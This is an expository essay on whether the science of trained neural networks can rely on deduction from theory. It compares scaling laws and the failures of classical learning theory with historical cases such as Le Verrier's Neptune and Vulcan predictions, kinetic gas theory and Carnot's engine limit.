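# Is the Science of Trained Neural Networks Ready for Deduction from Theory?

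## What would it mean to deduce how a trained network behaves?

A trained neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from data. Programmers write a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure changes those numbers until the function does well on examples. The finished program may translate, write code or recognise faces, although nobody wrote rules for these tasks. Because there are no written rules to read, researchers mostly find out what the program will do by building and testing it.

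Deducing a network's behaviour from theory means deriving a prediction from stated principles and assumptions before measuring the result, as an engineer calculates how far a beam will sag before anyone cuts the steel. People disagree about whether the science of trained networks is mature enough to rely on such deductions. Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimistic in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), and propose the name "learning mechanics" for the theory they expect. (Deep learning means training networks with many layers.) They concede that practitioners still train networks by methods found largely through trial and error.

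### A training run

Four things define a training run. The architecture is the form of the function, meaning how many layers it has, how many units are in each layer (the width), and how one layer feeds the next. The data are the training examples, and the loss is a number measuring how wrong the network's outputs are on them. The update rule changes the network's adjustable numbers, or parameters, a little at a time to reduce the loss.

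Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, for example, is a language model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It has 6,701,811,712 parameters in 33 layers, with a width of 3,328. It was trained on about 7 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and mathematical writing, in 53,131 steps of roughly 131,000 tokens each. To calculate the loss for a model of this kind, we take the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token that actually came next, and average the results over the text. The negative logarithm is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for a probability of one half, and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred.

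In its plainest form the update rule is one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ (theta) stands for the whole list of parameters, and t counts steps, so θ(t) is the list after t steps. L(θ(t)) is the loss with those parameters. The gradient, ∇L, lists a slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. Subtracting the gradient moves each parameter against its slope, and η (eta), the learning rate, scales the move. A parameter at 0.30 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves to 0.28. This rule, called gradient descent, is applied repeatedly, starting from θ(0), which is usually a list of random numbers. Large runs use the same loop with more elaborate versions of the rule. Marin's version, for example, also keeps the overall size of each block of parameters where it started.

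Training sets the parameters. Before training starts, people choose the hyperparameters, which include the learning rate, the batch size (how many examples go into each step), the width and the number of layers.

People want a low loss on the training examples as a means to generalisation, which is good performance on examples that the network did not train on. The training data alone cannot determine how well a network generalises. Infinitely many curves pass through the same five points but give different values elsewhere. Similarly, many different settings of a large network's parameters may fit the training data equally well. The architecture and the training method make some of these solutions more likely than others, a tendency that researchers call inductive bias. Any theory of generalisation has to account for this bias.

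### Deriving an answer and extending a trend

Suppose a laboratory has trained several small networks and wants to know what loss a network ten times larger would reach on new text. It could try to derive the answer from theory, or it could measure the small networks' losses and extend the trend.

A derivation starts from principles, which are general statements that hold across many cases, such as the update rule. It adds auxiliary assumptions, such as "the network is very wide", which the calculation needs but which are not part of the theory itself. It also uses the starting conditions, or the facts of the particular case. The result follows mathematically from all three.

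A training run with a single parameter θ shows how such a deduction works. Assume that the loss is a parabola, L = ½aθ², where a is its steepness. The slope is aθ, so each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the parameter by (1 − ηa), and after t steps θ(t) = (1 − ηa)^t θ(0). The principle is the update rule, the auxiliary assumption is the parabola, and the starting conditions are θ(0), a and η. The formula gives the parameter at step 53,131 without computing the earlier steps. It also shows that training fails if ηa is greater than 2, because the parameter then overshoots further at every step and the loss grows without limit.

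The choice of assumptions matters more for a larger network. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) derives the test loss (the loss on fresh examples) of models simple enough to solve. It assumes that the data varies strongly in a few directions and that the variation in the rest weakens as a power law. In a plain linear model, the loss then falls as a power of the number of examples, as long as examples are scarce compared with the model's features. This model gives no matching law for experiments to test as the number of features changes, so the paper needs a richer model, which separates the features latent in the data from those the model computes.

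For real language models, Simon and colleagues report that no framework can yet robustly predict, across realistic settings, how fast loss falls. The nearest thing to a success concerns ten times more data instead of a ten times larger network. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, begin with a principle from statistics: a network can exploit a link between two tokens only if there is enough training text for the link to stand out from chance. In a text of P tokens, chance fluctuations have a size of about 1/√P. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart weakens roughly as n^(−β), where β is a number measured on the text. Setting the two equal shows how far back the network can usefully look, a distance that grows as P^(1/(2β)). Uncertainty about the next token also shrinks towards a floor as the visible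 context lengthens, roughly as n^(−γ). Combining these gives

loss − floor ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

On TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's tales, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent should be 0.185. On Wikipedia articles it should be 0.141. Ten times as much text should therefore remove about 35% of the avoidable loss on TinyStories and about 28% on Wikipedia. Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks from scratch on both datasets, and the measured exponents matched the predictions, within the error bars, over most of the range on TinyStories and all of it on Wikipedia.

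This is an impressive result, with some qualifications. The formula gives only the rate at which the avoidable loss shrinks, so the floor and the starting level have to be measured. The researchers estimated one of its inputs, γ, from the losses of networks they had already trained, because counting long contexts directly is infeasible, and they checked that different architectures gave the same value. The calculation doesn't use the update rule. It accounts for training only through an auxiliary assumption that the network quickly makes good use of everything within its reach. In these experiments that reach was a few tens of tokens, while current systems take in contexts of more than a hundred thousand.

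Extending a trend requires much less. The laboratory trains networks of several sizes, plots the loss against the number of parameters N, and finds the constants that fit a curve such as L = floor + A·N^(−α) to the points. It then reads off the value at 10N. Researchers call such a curve a scaling law, and its predictions can be very accurate. In the project that produced the 6.7-billion-parameter model above, Marin registered a forecast in advance for its largest run, a network of 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 300 times less computation than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

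The fitted curve is much more accurate, but it does not explain when it should stop working. Cagnetta and colleagues can predict that their formula should break down once the useful reach approaches the longest context the network accepts, and that shallow networks should not follow it at all, because they would violate the assumption of fast learning. A fitted curve comes only with statistical error bars. In a controlled simulation, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that the standard error bars are too narrow when forecasting beyond the range of the measurements, which is where the laboratory needs them.

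### Known equations and underivable outcomes

In most sciences, people have to infer the governing equations from observation, but for neural networks, people wrote them. Anyone running the training can also record every parameter, gradient and loss value at every step, without a measuring instrument. Simon and colleagues say that the obstacle to deducing a network's behavior is complexity, not opacity.

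Part of the complexity comes from the number of variables and the way they interact. A complete record of the parameters in Marin's run would hold about 356 trillion numbers. In a network, the slope for each parameter depends nonlinearly on the current values of the others, whereas in the one-parameter run it depends only on θ. There is therefore no general way to split the problem into small pieces, solve them separately and add up the answers.

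Even small networks can be hard to deduce. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped which hyperparameters let training succeed and which make it diverge. For the single parameter above, the border between the two is ηa = 2. For small networks, he found a fractal border, which shows new detail at every magnification across more than ten orders of magnitude. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) describes these networks as having one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 parameters in all, and gives the border's fractal dimension as between 1.17 and 1.98, depending on the configuration (a smooth line has dimension 1, a filled area 2). It seems unlikely that any short formula describes such a border exactly, though training may still be quite orderly at settings well inside the region where it succeeds.

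The final parameters also depend on the starting point. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025, *The Butterfly Effect*) found that extremely small changes to the parameters early in training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. To derive the final parameters, a theorist would therefore need to know the early ones extremely precisely, not just that they were random.

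The data pose another difficulty, because L depends on every training example. Solving the equation for a language model would therefore require a usable mathematical description of language, which nobody has. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down the function that distinguishes dogs from cats given the pixel values of a photograph; people train networks because such functions are so hard to write down. Cagnetta and colleagues avoided this problem by using two measured exponents in place of a whole body of text. That was enough for one average quantity, but there is no reason to expect the same two numbers to determine anything more detailed.

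In a strict sense, a computer derives the outcome of training when it applies the update rule 53,131 times. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a large-scale property of a system "weakly emergent" if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation. His main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The rule fits in a sentence, yet the only known way to learn whether a certain pattern of five live cells would grow for ever was to run it.

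Bedau also explains why such derivations give little understanding. They are full of accidental detail, can be too long and shapeless for anyone to grasp as a whole, and can hide a simpler explanation that would also hold for other starting conditions. The laboratory with the ten times larger network has a more practical problem, because running the update rule for that network is the same as training it. The laboratory would have to pay for the training that the prediction was supposed to avoid. One run also doesn't show what would have happened with a different learning rate.

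None of this proves that trained networks are beyond theory. Bedau's definition requires that no shortcut exists, not just that none has been found, and nobody has shown that for a network's loss. *Setting the Demons Loose*, a philosophical paper on the related idea of computational irreducibility (that the quickest way to learn the outcome of some processes is to run them), argues that irreducibility does not guarantee unpredictability. Marin's forecast fits that view, since it predicted a run's loss with one three-hundredth of the run's compute. It may well be that only training can produce the exact values of the 25 billion parameters, while averages over many parameters and examples obey rules simple enough to derive. Simon and colleagues place their hopes in such averages.

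### Three targets for deduction

How much deduction can achieve thus depends on what we want to deduce, and "how the network behaves" covers at least three things. One is the course of training and the final loss, as in the example so far. Another is what the network learns internally, meaning the input features its units come to represent and the steps that turn them into an output. The third is how the network acts in new situations. Simon and colleagues compare the study of these three to physics, biology and psychology. They expect learning mechanics to be the physics, and they place it furthest from the psychology, where they include a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

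Predicting the loss is not enough to predict even simple test scores. Marin reports that in its smaller runs, accuracy on standard benchmarks stays near chance while the probabilities behind the answers improve smoothly. To forecast accuracy, the team had to fit another curve, based on a separate pool of models, to convert probabilities into scores. Those benchmarks have fixed questions with known answers. But a laboratory has no such curve to fit when it wants to know how its larger network will act if a user asks for something unlike anything in the training text. The loss doesn't cover such requests either, because it is an average over text of a familiar kind.

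## When have other sciences been able to rely on deduction?

Other sciences came to rely on deduction gradually, one kind of question at a time, and usually after a long period of measurement and trial. The most successful deductive science of the nineteenth century was celestial mechanics, which calculates the motions of the planets from Newton's laws. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict the position of Neptune, and astronomers found it close to where he said it would be. In 1859 he used the same method to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit by undiscovered bodies closer to the Sun, but the bodies he proposed were never found.

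### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path by 50 to 100 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). Urbain Le Verrier, an astronomer in Paris, took up the problem in 1845. He recalculated the pulls of Jupiter and Saturn and reworked the old observations, but the remaining discrepancy was too large to be observational error. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, describes how Le Verrier rejected several other explanations, including a resisting medium in space, a large moon and a comet. He would consider altering the law of gravity only if everything else failed, so the remaining explanation was an unseen planet.

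Astronomers normally calculated a planet's effects from its mass and orbit. Le Verrier had to infer an unknown planet's mass and orbit from its effects on Uranus. The data could not determine both, because a heavy planet far away would disturb Uranus much as a lighter one closer in would. According to *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016), he took a starting distance from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern that fitted the known planets' distances from the Sun but had no physical theory behind it. The rule put the next planet at about 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun.

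Le Verrier published his predicted position on 31 August 1846, and on 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. The letter arrived on 23 September, and Galle found the planet that same night, 52 minutes of arc (a little under one degree) from the predicted place. The rest of the prediction was much less accurate:

| | Le Verrier's prediction | Neptune |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | 36.15 | 30.11 |
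| Time to circle the Sun (years) | 217.4 | 164.8 |
| Eccentricity of the orbit (circle = 0) | 0.108 | 0.009 |
| Mass (Sun = 1) | 1/9,300 | 1/19,400 |

Le Verrier had even stated that Neptune's mean distance from the Sun must lie between 35.04 and 37.90 astronomical units, which excludes the true value. Benjamin Peirce, a mathematician at Harvard, called the discovery a "happy accident". Le Verrier replied that the data had always fixed the planet's direction better than its distance. He had placed Neptune too far out and made it too heavy, and the two errors largely cancelled. Krajnović mostly takes his side, because the predicted orbit ran close to the real one around the time of the discovery. The calculation therefore reliably showed where to point a telescope in 1846, but most of the other things Le Verrier derived from it were unreliable.

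In 1859 Le Verrier calculated that the pull of the other planets should make the point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun move round the Sun by 526.7 seconds of arc per century. Timings of 21 passages of Mercury across the Sun's face, made between 1697 and 1848, required 38 more. He considered raising his estimate of Venus's mass by a tenth, but that would have made the calculated change in the tilt of the Earth's axis wrong. So he again proposed unseen matter, either a planet inside Mercury's orbit or a swarm of small bodies. When an amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing something cross the Sun, Le Verrier travelled to question him and inspect his instruments, then presented the sighting to the Academy of Sciences. He went on searching for years for the planet, which he called Vulcan, but it does not exist.

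This time the law of gravity was at fault. Small repairs to Newton's law did not work. As Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, recount, Asaph Hall showed that Mercury's motion would come out right if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, but the change gave wrong results for other planets. Einstein's general theory of relativity solved the problem in 1915. In that theory a planet's orbit turns a little further on each circuit than Newton's laws imply, by an angle of

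6πGM/(c²p)

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and p is a length that measures the orbit's size, about 55.5 million kilometres for Mercury. The formula gives 0.10 seconds of arc per orbit, or 43 per century. Simon Newcomb had already put the unexplained motion at 42.95 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*, so Einstein's result was a retrodiction, a derivation of something already known.

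The formula also shows where Newton's law can be trusted. Because p is in the denominator, the correction is largest for small orbits, and it is negligible for Uranus. But Newton's theory did not include this limit, so Le Verrier could not tell from his calculations that Mercury was a different kind of case.

### Gases and steam engines

In both cases Le Verrier started from a theory. In the study of gases and heat, people had reliable measurements or working machines long before they had a theory to deduce from.

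Robert Boyle reported in 1662 that halving the volume of a fixed amount of air at a steady temperature doubles its pressure. In 1802 Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac reported that different gases all expand by the same fraction when their temperature rises by the same amount. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 for the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a collection of moving molecules, but most physicists adopted it only after Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell developed it in the late 1850s, nearly two centuries after Boyle's measurements.

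Boyle's law follows from the kinetic theory in a few steps. A molecule of mass m bouncing at speed v between two walls a distance L apart hits one of them every 2L/v seconds. Each hit reverses its momentum, a change of 2mv, so its average force on that wall is mv²/L. Adding up N molecules that move in all three dimensions, and dividing by the wall's area, gives

pressure × volume = ⅓Nmv²

where v² is now an average over the molecules. If the temperature fixes that average, pressure times volume stays constant. (Whether such a derivation also explains the law, as the philosopher Carl Hempel held, is a separate question.)

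This was another retrodiction, and stronger evidence came from results that nobody expected. In 1860 Maxwell derived that a gas's viscosity, its internal friction, does not depend on its density. His own experiments later confirmed this over a wide range of pressures, although one would expect a thin gas to drag less than a dense one. However, the same theory also gave the ratio of a gas's heat capacity at constant pressure to its heat capacity at constant volume. For air it should have been 1.333, but the measured value was about 1.408. Physicists could not explain the difference until they had quantum mechanics.

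The derivation of Boyle's law also assumes that molecules have no size and do not attract each other. Johannes van der Waals added corrections for both in 1873, which let physicists estimate the error in the simple law. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the corrections are about 0.4% at atmospheric pressure and more than 20% at fifty atmospheres.

Steam engines, too, were in use long before there was a general theory of them. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water from a mine in 1712, and in 1769 James Watt patented a version that used much less fuel. Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of what such engines can do in 1824, and Clausius and William Thomson (later Lord Kelvin) developed it into thermodynamics around 1850.

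Carnot imagined an ideal engine that could also run in reverse, using work to move heat from a cold place to a hot one. If another engine got more work out of the same heat, it could drive the ideal engine backwards, return the heat to where it came from, and have work left over. Repeating this would produce unlimited work from nothing. Carnot took that to be impossible and concluded that no engine can do better than the ideal one. In modern terms, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C the limit is 26%, whereas Watt's engines converted a few per cent.

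Carnot had wrongly assumed that heat was an indestructible fluid, but Clausius was able to rebuild the argument without that assumption. Carnot's theory also proved accurate on a question unrelated to engines. In 1849 James Thomson, William's brother, deduced from it that pressure should lower the freezing point of water by 0.0075°C per atmosphere. William measured the effect the next year, at pressures of up to about 17 atmospheres, and the results agreed with the prediction to within a few per cent.

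People now rely on Carnot's limit without checking it case by case. An engineer can apply it to a design that nobody has built, because the argument for it doesn't depend on the engine's details. A theory can therefore be reliable about a limit or an average while explaining little about the mechanism.

### What philosophers take as signs of readiness

A field can't deduce much until its members agree on what to deduce from. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made such agreement central to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called the shared basis of a mature field its paradigm, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* says that one function of a paradigm is to "supply puzzles for scientists to solve". Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools compete. Stark's *maturing scientific communities* summarises Kuhn's view that one school typically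 wins, and that historians can usually date the change only to a general period. Agreement doesn't guarantee correct deductions, though. Astronomers in 1859 shared a firm paradigm, and they used it to infer the existence of Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

They also had good instruments, which younger sciences often lack. To check a thermometer, one seems to need the true temperature, which only a thermometer can give. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how physicists got out of this circle. By the early nineteenth century they had fixed 0 and 100 at the freezing and boiling points of water, but thermometers filled with different liquids disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol thermometer read about 44 and a water thermometer about 26. No theory of heat was good enough to settle which was right.

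In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault took the more modest approach of comparing thermometers of the same type with one another, reasoning that a type could not be right if its own thermometers disagreed. Air thermometers agreed most closely. This gave physicists a steady scale to work with, though it did not prove that the scale gave the true temperature. Thomson later used Carnot's theory to define a better scale. Chang argues that measurement and theory improve each other in turns, and that the early steps have to be taken without much theory.

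Even with good measurements, a failed prediction does not show which premise is false. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher, is the usual source for this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* illustrates it with Newton's laws, which on their own predict nothing about the night sky. To get a prediction, an astronomer must add assumptions about which bodies exist, how heavy they are and how they are moving. If the prediction fails, logic alone shows only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false. Le Verrier's calculations showed that both Uranus and Mercury were out of place, but the false premise was the list of planets for Uranus and the law of gravity for Mercury.

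*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) gives an example from chemistry. William Prout suggested that all atoms are built from hydrogen, which implies that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. But chemists measured chlorine's at 35.5. They could give up Prout's idea, or they could doubt that their carefully purified chlorine was a single substance. The doubt would have been justified, because chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. These atoms behave so similarly that the purification methods of the day could not separate them.

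Nancy Cartwright makes a stronger objection to deduction in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), where she argues that fundamental laws are strictly true only of the simplified objects in physicists' models. The law of gravity, for example, gives the actual force between two bodies only if nothing else, such as electric charge, is acting on them. In later work she uses the philosopher Otto Neurath's example of a banknote dropped in a windy square. Gravity acts on the banknote, but physicists have no usable model in mechanics of where it will land.

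One reply to Cartwright is that physicists use idealised laws all the time and are rarely misled. Van der Waals's corrections suggest why. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules have no size, but a chemist can estimate how much error this causes at a given pressure. Nobody can make such an estimate for the banknote. Cartwright's argument is therefore most worrying where a model leaves something out and nobody can tell how much it matters.

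Lakatos judged a science by its record over time. He saw it as a research programme, a series of theories that share core principles while their auxiliary assumptions change. A programme is progressive if its new versions predict unexpected facts and some of those predictions turn out to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the return of Halley's comet as one of his main examples. On a strict reading of this standard, Einstein would get credit for predicting how much the Sun bends starlight, which astronomers checked at an eclipse in 1919, but not for explaining the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which was already known.

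This is a sensible way to decide which programme deserves more work, but it is less useful for deciding which predictions to leave unchecked. Newtonian astronomy was highly progressive when Le Verrier predicted that one or more unseen bodies orbited the Sun inside Mercury's orbit, but astronomers never found them.

### The case for bold deduction

Scientists who waited for all these signs of readiness would have missed important results such as Carnot's theorem, which came from a mistaken theory of heat, and Bernoulli's derivation, which was more than a century early. Lakatos describes Karl Popper's recipe for science as bold conjecture followed by severe testing, so scientists need not wait for a theory to be proved before drawing conclusions from it. Popper also allowed that sticking with a theory that seems to be failing has some value, because scientists who drop it too early never find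 out how much it could do.

Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is perhaps the best example. In it, electrons circled the nucleus without giving off light, although the electrical theory Bohr otherwise relied on implied that they must. Lakatos thought Bohr was right to carry on despite the contradiction. The model predicted that a constant in the formula for the light from helium with one electron missing would be 4 times the constant for hydrogen. The spectroscopist Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016. Bohr had treated the nucleus as fixed, and when he allowed it to move slightly he got 4.00163, which matched the measurement to five figures. The model failed, however, for ordinary helium, which has two electrons.

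These cases are a good argument for using deduction to propose hypotheses. Spectroscopists could compare Bohr's numbers with their own, and Galle could test Le Verrier's prediction in an evening. Even the search for Vulcan took little more than observing time. When a test takes little effort and someone will carry it out, a theory that is right one time in five may be well worth having.

When people rely on a deduction without checking it, nobody will catch a mistake before it does harm. Sailors in Le Verrier's day found their position from tables that astronomers had calculated years ahead, and they could not test the tables first. The tables were safe to use because their errors were too small to endanger a ship. An error of 43 seconds of arc per century in Mercury's orbit, though important to physicists, makes no difference to a sailor. The successes of Carnot and Bohr do not show that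 a young science can be relied on in this way, because other people checked their results.

### Errors in a long argument

A deduction with many steps can be unreliable even when each step looks quite safe. Suppose that an argument has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of being right, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all ten are right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35%. For the whole argument to be 90% reliable, each step would have to be about 99% reliable.

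The steps of a real argument are seldom independent. If they all depend on one shared assumption, they may all be right or all be wrong, and the argument could be as reliable as a single step. The 35% is also not the chance that the conclusion is true, since a faulty argument can reach a true conclusion, as Carnot's did. But someone who has only the argument to go on cannot count on that.

A long deduction is more reliable if researchers can test its steps by experiment along the way. Suppose a test catches 90% of wrong results and never rejects a right one. If 90 of every 100 steps are right, all 90 pass, and so does 1 of the 10 wrong ones. A step that passes is therefore right 90 times out of 91, or about 99% of the time. If the first nine steps of an argument pass and the tenth, which gives the conclusion, is untested, the whole argument is about 81% reliable (0.989⁹ × 0.9).

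Testing each step also helps with Duhem's problem, because researchers learn which step to repair. If they test only the final conclusion and it fails, any of the ten steps could be wrong. Le Verrier did some of this checking for Uranus when he reworked the observations and the pulls of the known planets before adding a new one. He could not check the new planet's distance, which he had taken from the Titius–Bode rule.

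Even if the corrections in a calculation are shrinking, the terms left out may still be large. In 1840, Le Verrier was studying how the planets' orbits change over very long periods. According to Laskar, he calculated the main rate at which Jupiter's orbit turns as 22.43 seconds of arc per year. His next correction added only 0.32, so he concluded that further terms would hardly matter. But he had neglected a different kind of term. George Hill later included it and obtained 27.73, a change about sixteen times as large as Le Verrier's correction. The modern value is 28.25.

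### Five tests for relying on deduction

The five tests below are a synthesis of these cases and arguments. Neither Kuhn nor Lakatos nor any of the other philosophers above proposed them as a set. People can rely on a deduction without checking its conclusion to the extent that it meets these conditions:

1. The quantities in it are measurable. Before Regnault's comparisons, a precise claim about a temperature of 50 degrees could mean different things on different thermometers.
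2. The theory has a known range of validity. Chemists know roughly at what pressures the simple gas law stops working. Le Verrier did not know that Newton's law becomes less accurate close to the Sun.
3. The size of the error is estimable. Van der Waals's corrections make this possible for gases. Le Verrier's limits for Neptune's distance show that a stated margin of error can itself be wrong.
4. Someone has checked the auxiliary assumptions separately. Nobody had good grounds for extending the Titius–Bode rule beyond Uranus, and Neptune turned out to break it. The assumption that purified chlorine was a single substance had the same weakness.
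5. The theory has made new predictions, and experiments have confirmed them. Neptune's position, the viscosity of thin gases and the freezing point of water under pressure all count. Retrodictions count for less, because a theorist who already knows the answer may choose assumptions that lead to it, even without meaning to.

These conditions are matters of degree, and they apply to particular deductions more than to whole sciences. In 1859, Newtonian astronomy met all five well enough to predict Jupiter's position a year ahead. It failed the second for the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, and astronomers did not find out why until 1915.

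## Why did classical learning theory fail to account for deep networks?

Le Verrier's deduction about Mercury failed because one of its premises was false. A deduction from true premises can also be useless, if its conclusion is too weak to rule anything out. Statistical learning theory had this problem with deep networks. This branch of mathematics studies when a program that does well on its training examples will also do well on new ones. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved its central theorem in 1971, long before deep networks became successful.

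### One guarantee for every function

If a program sorts photographs into ten classes, its training error is the fraction of the training images it gets wrong, and its true error is the chance that it gets a new image wrong. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. Classical learning theory assumes that the training images and the new ones are independent random draws from the same source, but assumes nothing about what the images look like.

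If someone fixes the program before looking at the training images, whether it classifies each image correctly is like a toss of a biased coin. With n images, the chance that its error rate on them differs from its expected error rate on new images by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 50,000 images, the chance of a difference greater than one percentage point is less than 1 in 10,000.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a trained program, because training picks the program after seeing the images. If a million people each guess the results of twenty coin tosses, one of them will probably get all twenty right without any talent for prediction.

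The classical remedy is to bound the gap for every function that training could return. If there are M such functions, the chance that at least one has a gap greater than ε is at most M times the chance for a single function. Setting this product equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

gap ≤ √[(ln M + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for all M functions at once, and therefore for whichever one training selects. Researchers call this property uniform convergence.

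For a small collection of functions the guarantee is a good one. With a million functions, 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 1.3 percentage points. But Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used an image-recognition network with 1,649,402 parameters. If a computer stores each parameter in 32 bits, it can represent 2^(32 × 1,649,402) settings of this network, so ln M is about 36.6 million. The bound becomes

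gap ≤ √(36,600,000 / 100,000) ≈ 19

An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 gives no information about the network. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Bringing this one below 1 would take more than 18 million images.

Counting settings is crude, since many settings give the same function. Theorists usually measure capacity instead, which is how flexibly a class of functions can fit data. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that uniform convergence holds exactly when the capacity is finite, and that the guarantee is stronger when the capacity is smaller.

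However, the VC dimension of common kinds of network also grows with the number of parameters and layers, according to *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017). Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any set of labels on n examples, where d is the number of values describing each example. For their 50,000 images, that is just over 100,000 parameters.

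The one remaining hope for a useful bound was that gradient descent might reach only a small fraction of the functions an architecture can express, which could make the effective capacity much lower than the parameter count suggests.

### Networks that fitted random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing everything there was to learn. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that a frog might carry the label "truck". Then they trained the same network with the same hyperparameters on the true labels and on the random ones:

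| Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The network fitted the random labels perfectly, and training took only a little longer. It also fitted random labels when noise replaced the photographs. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

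The two networks in the table have the same architecture, training method and number of examples, so a bound that depends only on these must be the same for both. It has to be at least 0.90 to hold for the network trained on random labels, so it can't be close to the other network's gap of 0.14. This rules out the parameter count and the VC dimension as explanations of the difference. It also rules out uniform stability, a measure of how much a training method's result can change when one example changes, because uniform stability doesn't depend on the labels. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that, after this experiment, "nothing at all" could be the answer to what we can deduce about a network's test performance from its training performance.

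Regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, didn't explain the difference either, because the networks in the table used none. Adding two common forms of it raised test accuracy on the true labels to 89.05%, but the network already generalised well without them.

None of this contradicts the theorems. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds for every data source. A class with high capacity can still do well on data from particular sources, possibly including photographs.

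### Bounds that grew as networks improved

After 2016, many theorists replaced the parameter count in their generalization bounds with quantities measured on the trained network, such as how far its parameters had moved from their starting values. If training on real data keeps the parameters close to those values, the bound has to cover only the functions nearby. Unlike the parameter count, these quantities could differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones.

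Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, measured how such bounds changed with the number of training examples, n. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while two prominent bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data cut the test error by about 63% but made the bounds at least 4.8 times as large. With more examples to fit, the parameters moved further from their initial values, which raised the bounds more than the extra data lowered them. These runs updated the parameters after every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

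They then looked for a case in which no uniform bound could work, whatever class of functions they chose. In one experiment, they trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.1, a point in 1,000 dimensions was on. The network learned to do this well. The researchers then moved every training point straight in or out to the other sphere and relabeled it to match. The network misclassified these moved points.

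On their own, the moved points look exactly like an ordinary random sample from the two spheres. A uniform guarantee has to hold for nearly every ordinary sample paired with every network that training might return. That includes this sample and this network, for which the gap is close to 1. Excluding functions that training never produces doesn't help, because training produced this one. For a simple linear classifier, Nagarajan and Kolter proved that the best possible uniform bound can be at least 1 − ε even if every function in the class has a true error below ε.

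Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny irregularities around the training points. New points rarely land in these irregularities, so the network generalises well, but a uniform bound has to allow for them. The paper's proofs cover only specially constructed problems and bounds that limit the gap between training and test error in both directions. They leave open whether uniform convergence might work when training includes explicit regularisation.

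### Forty measures and thousands of networks

A bound that is much too large could still help an engineer choose between two networks if it rose and fell with the actual gap between training and test error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested whether about forty measures track the gap in this way, some taken from theorems and some from earlier experiments. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped each run at about the same training loss, so the networks fitted the training data almost equally well, but the networks generalised very differently. With repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

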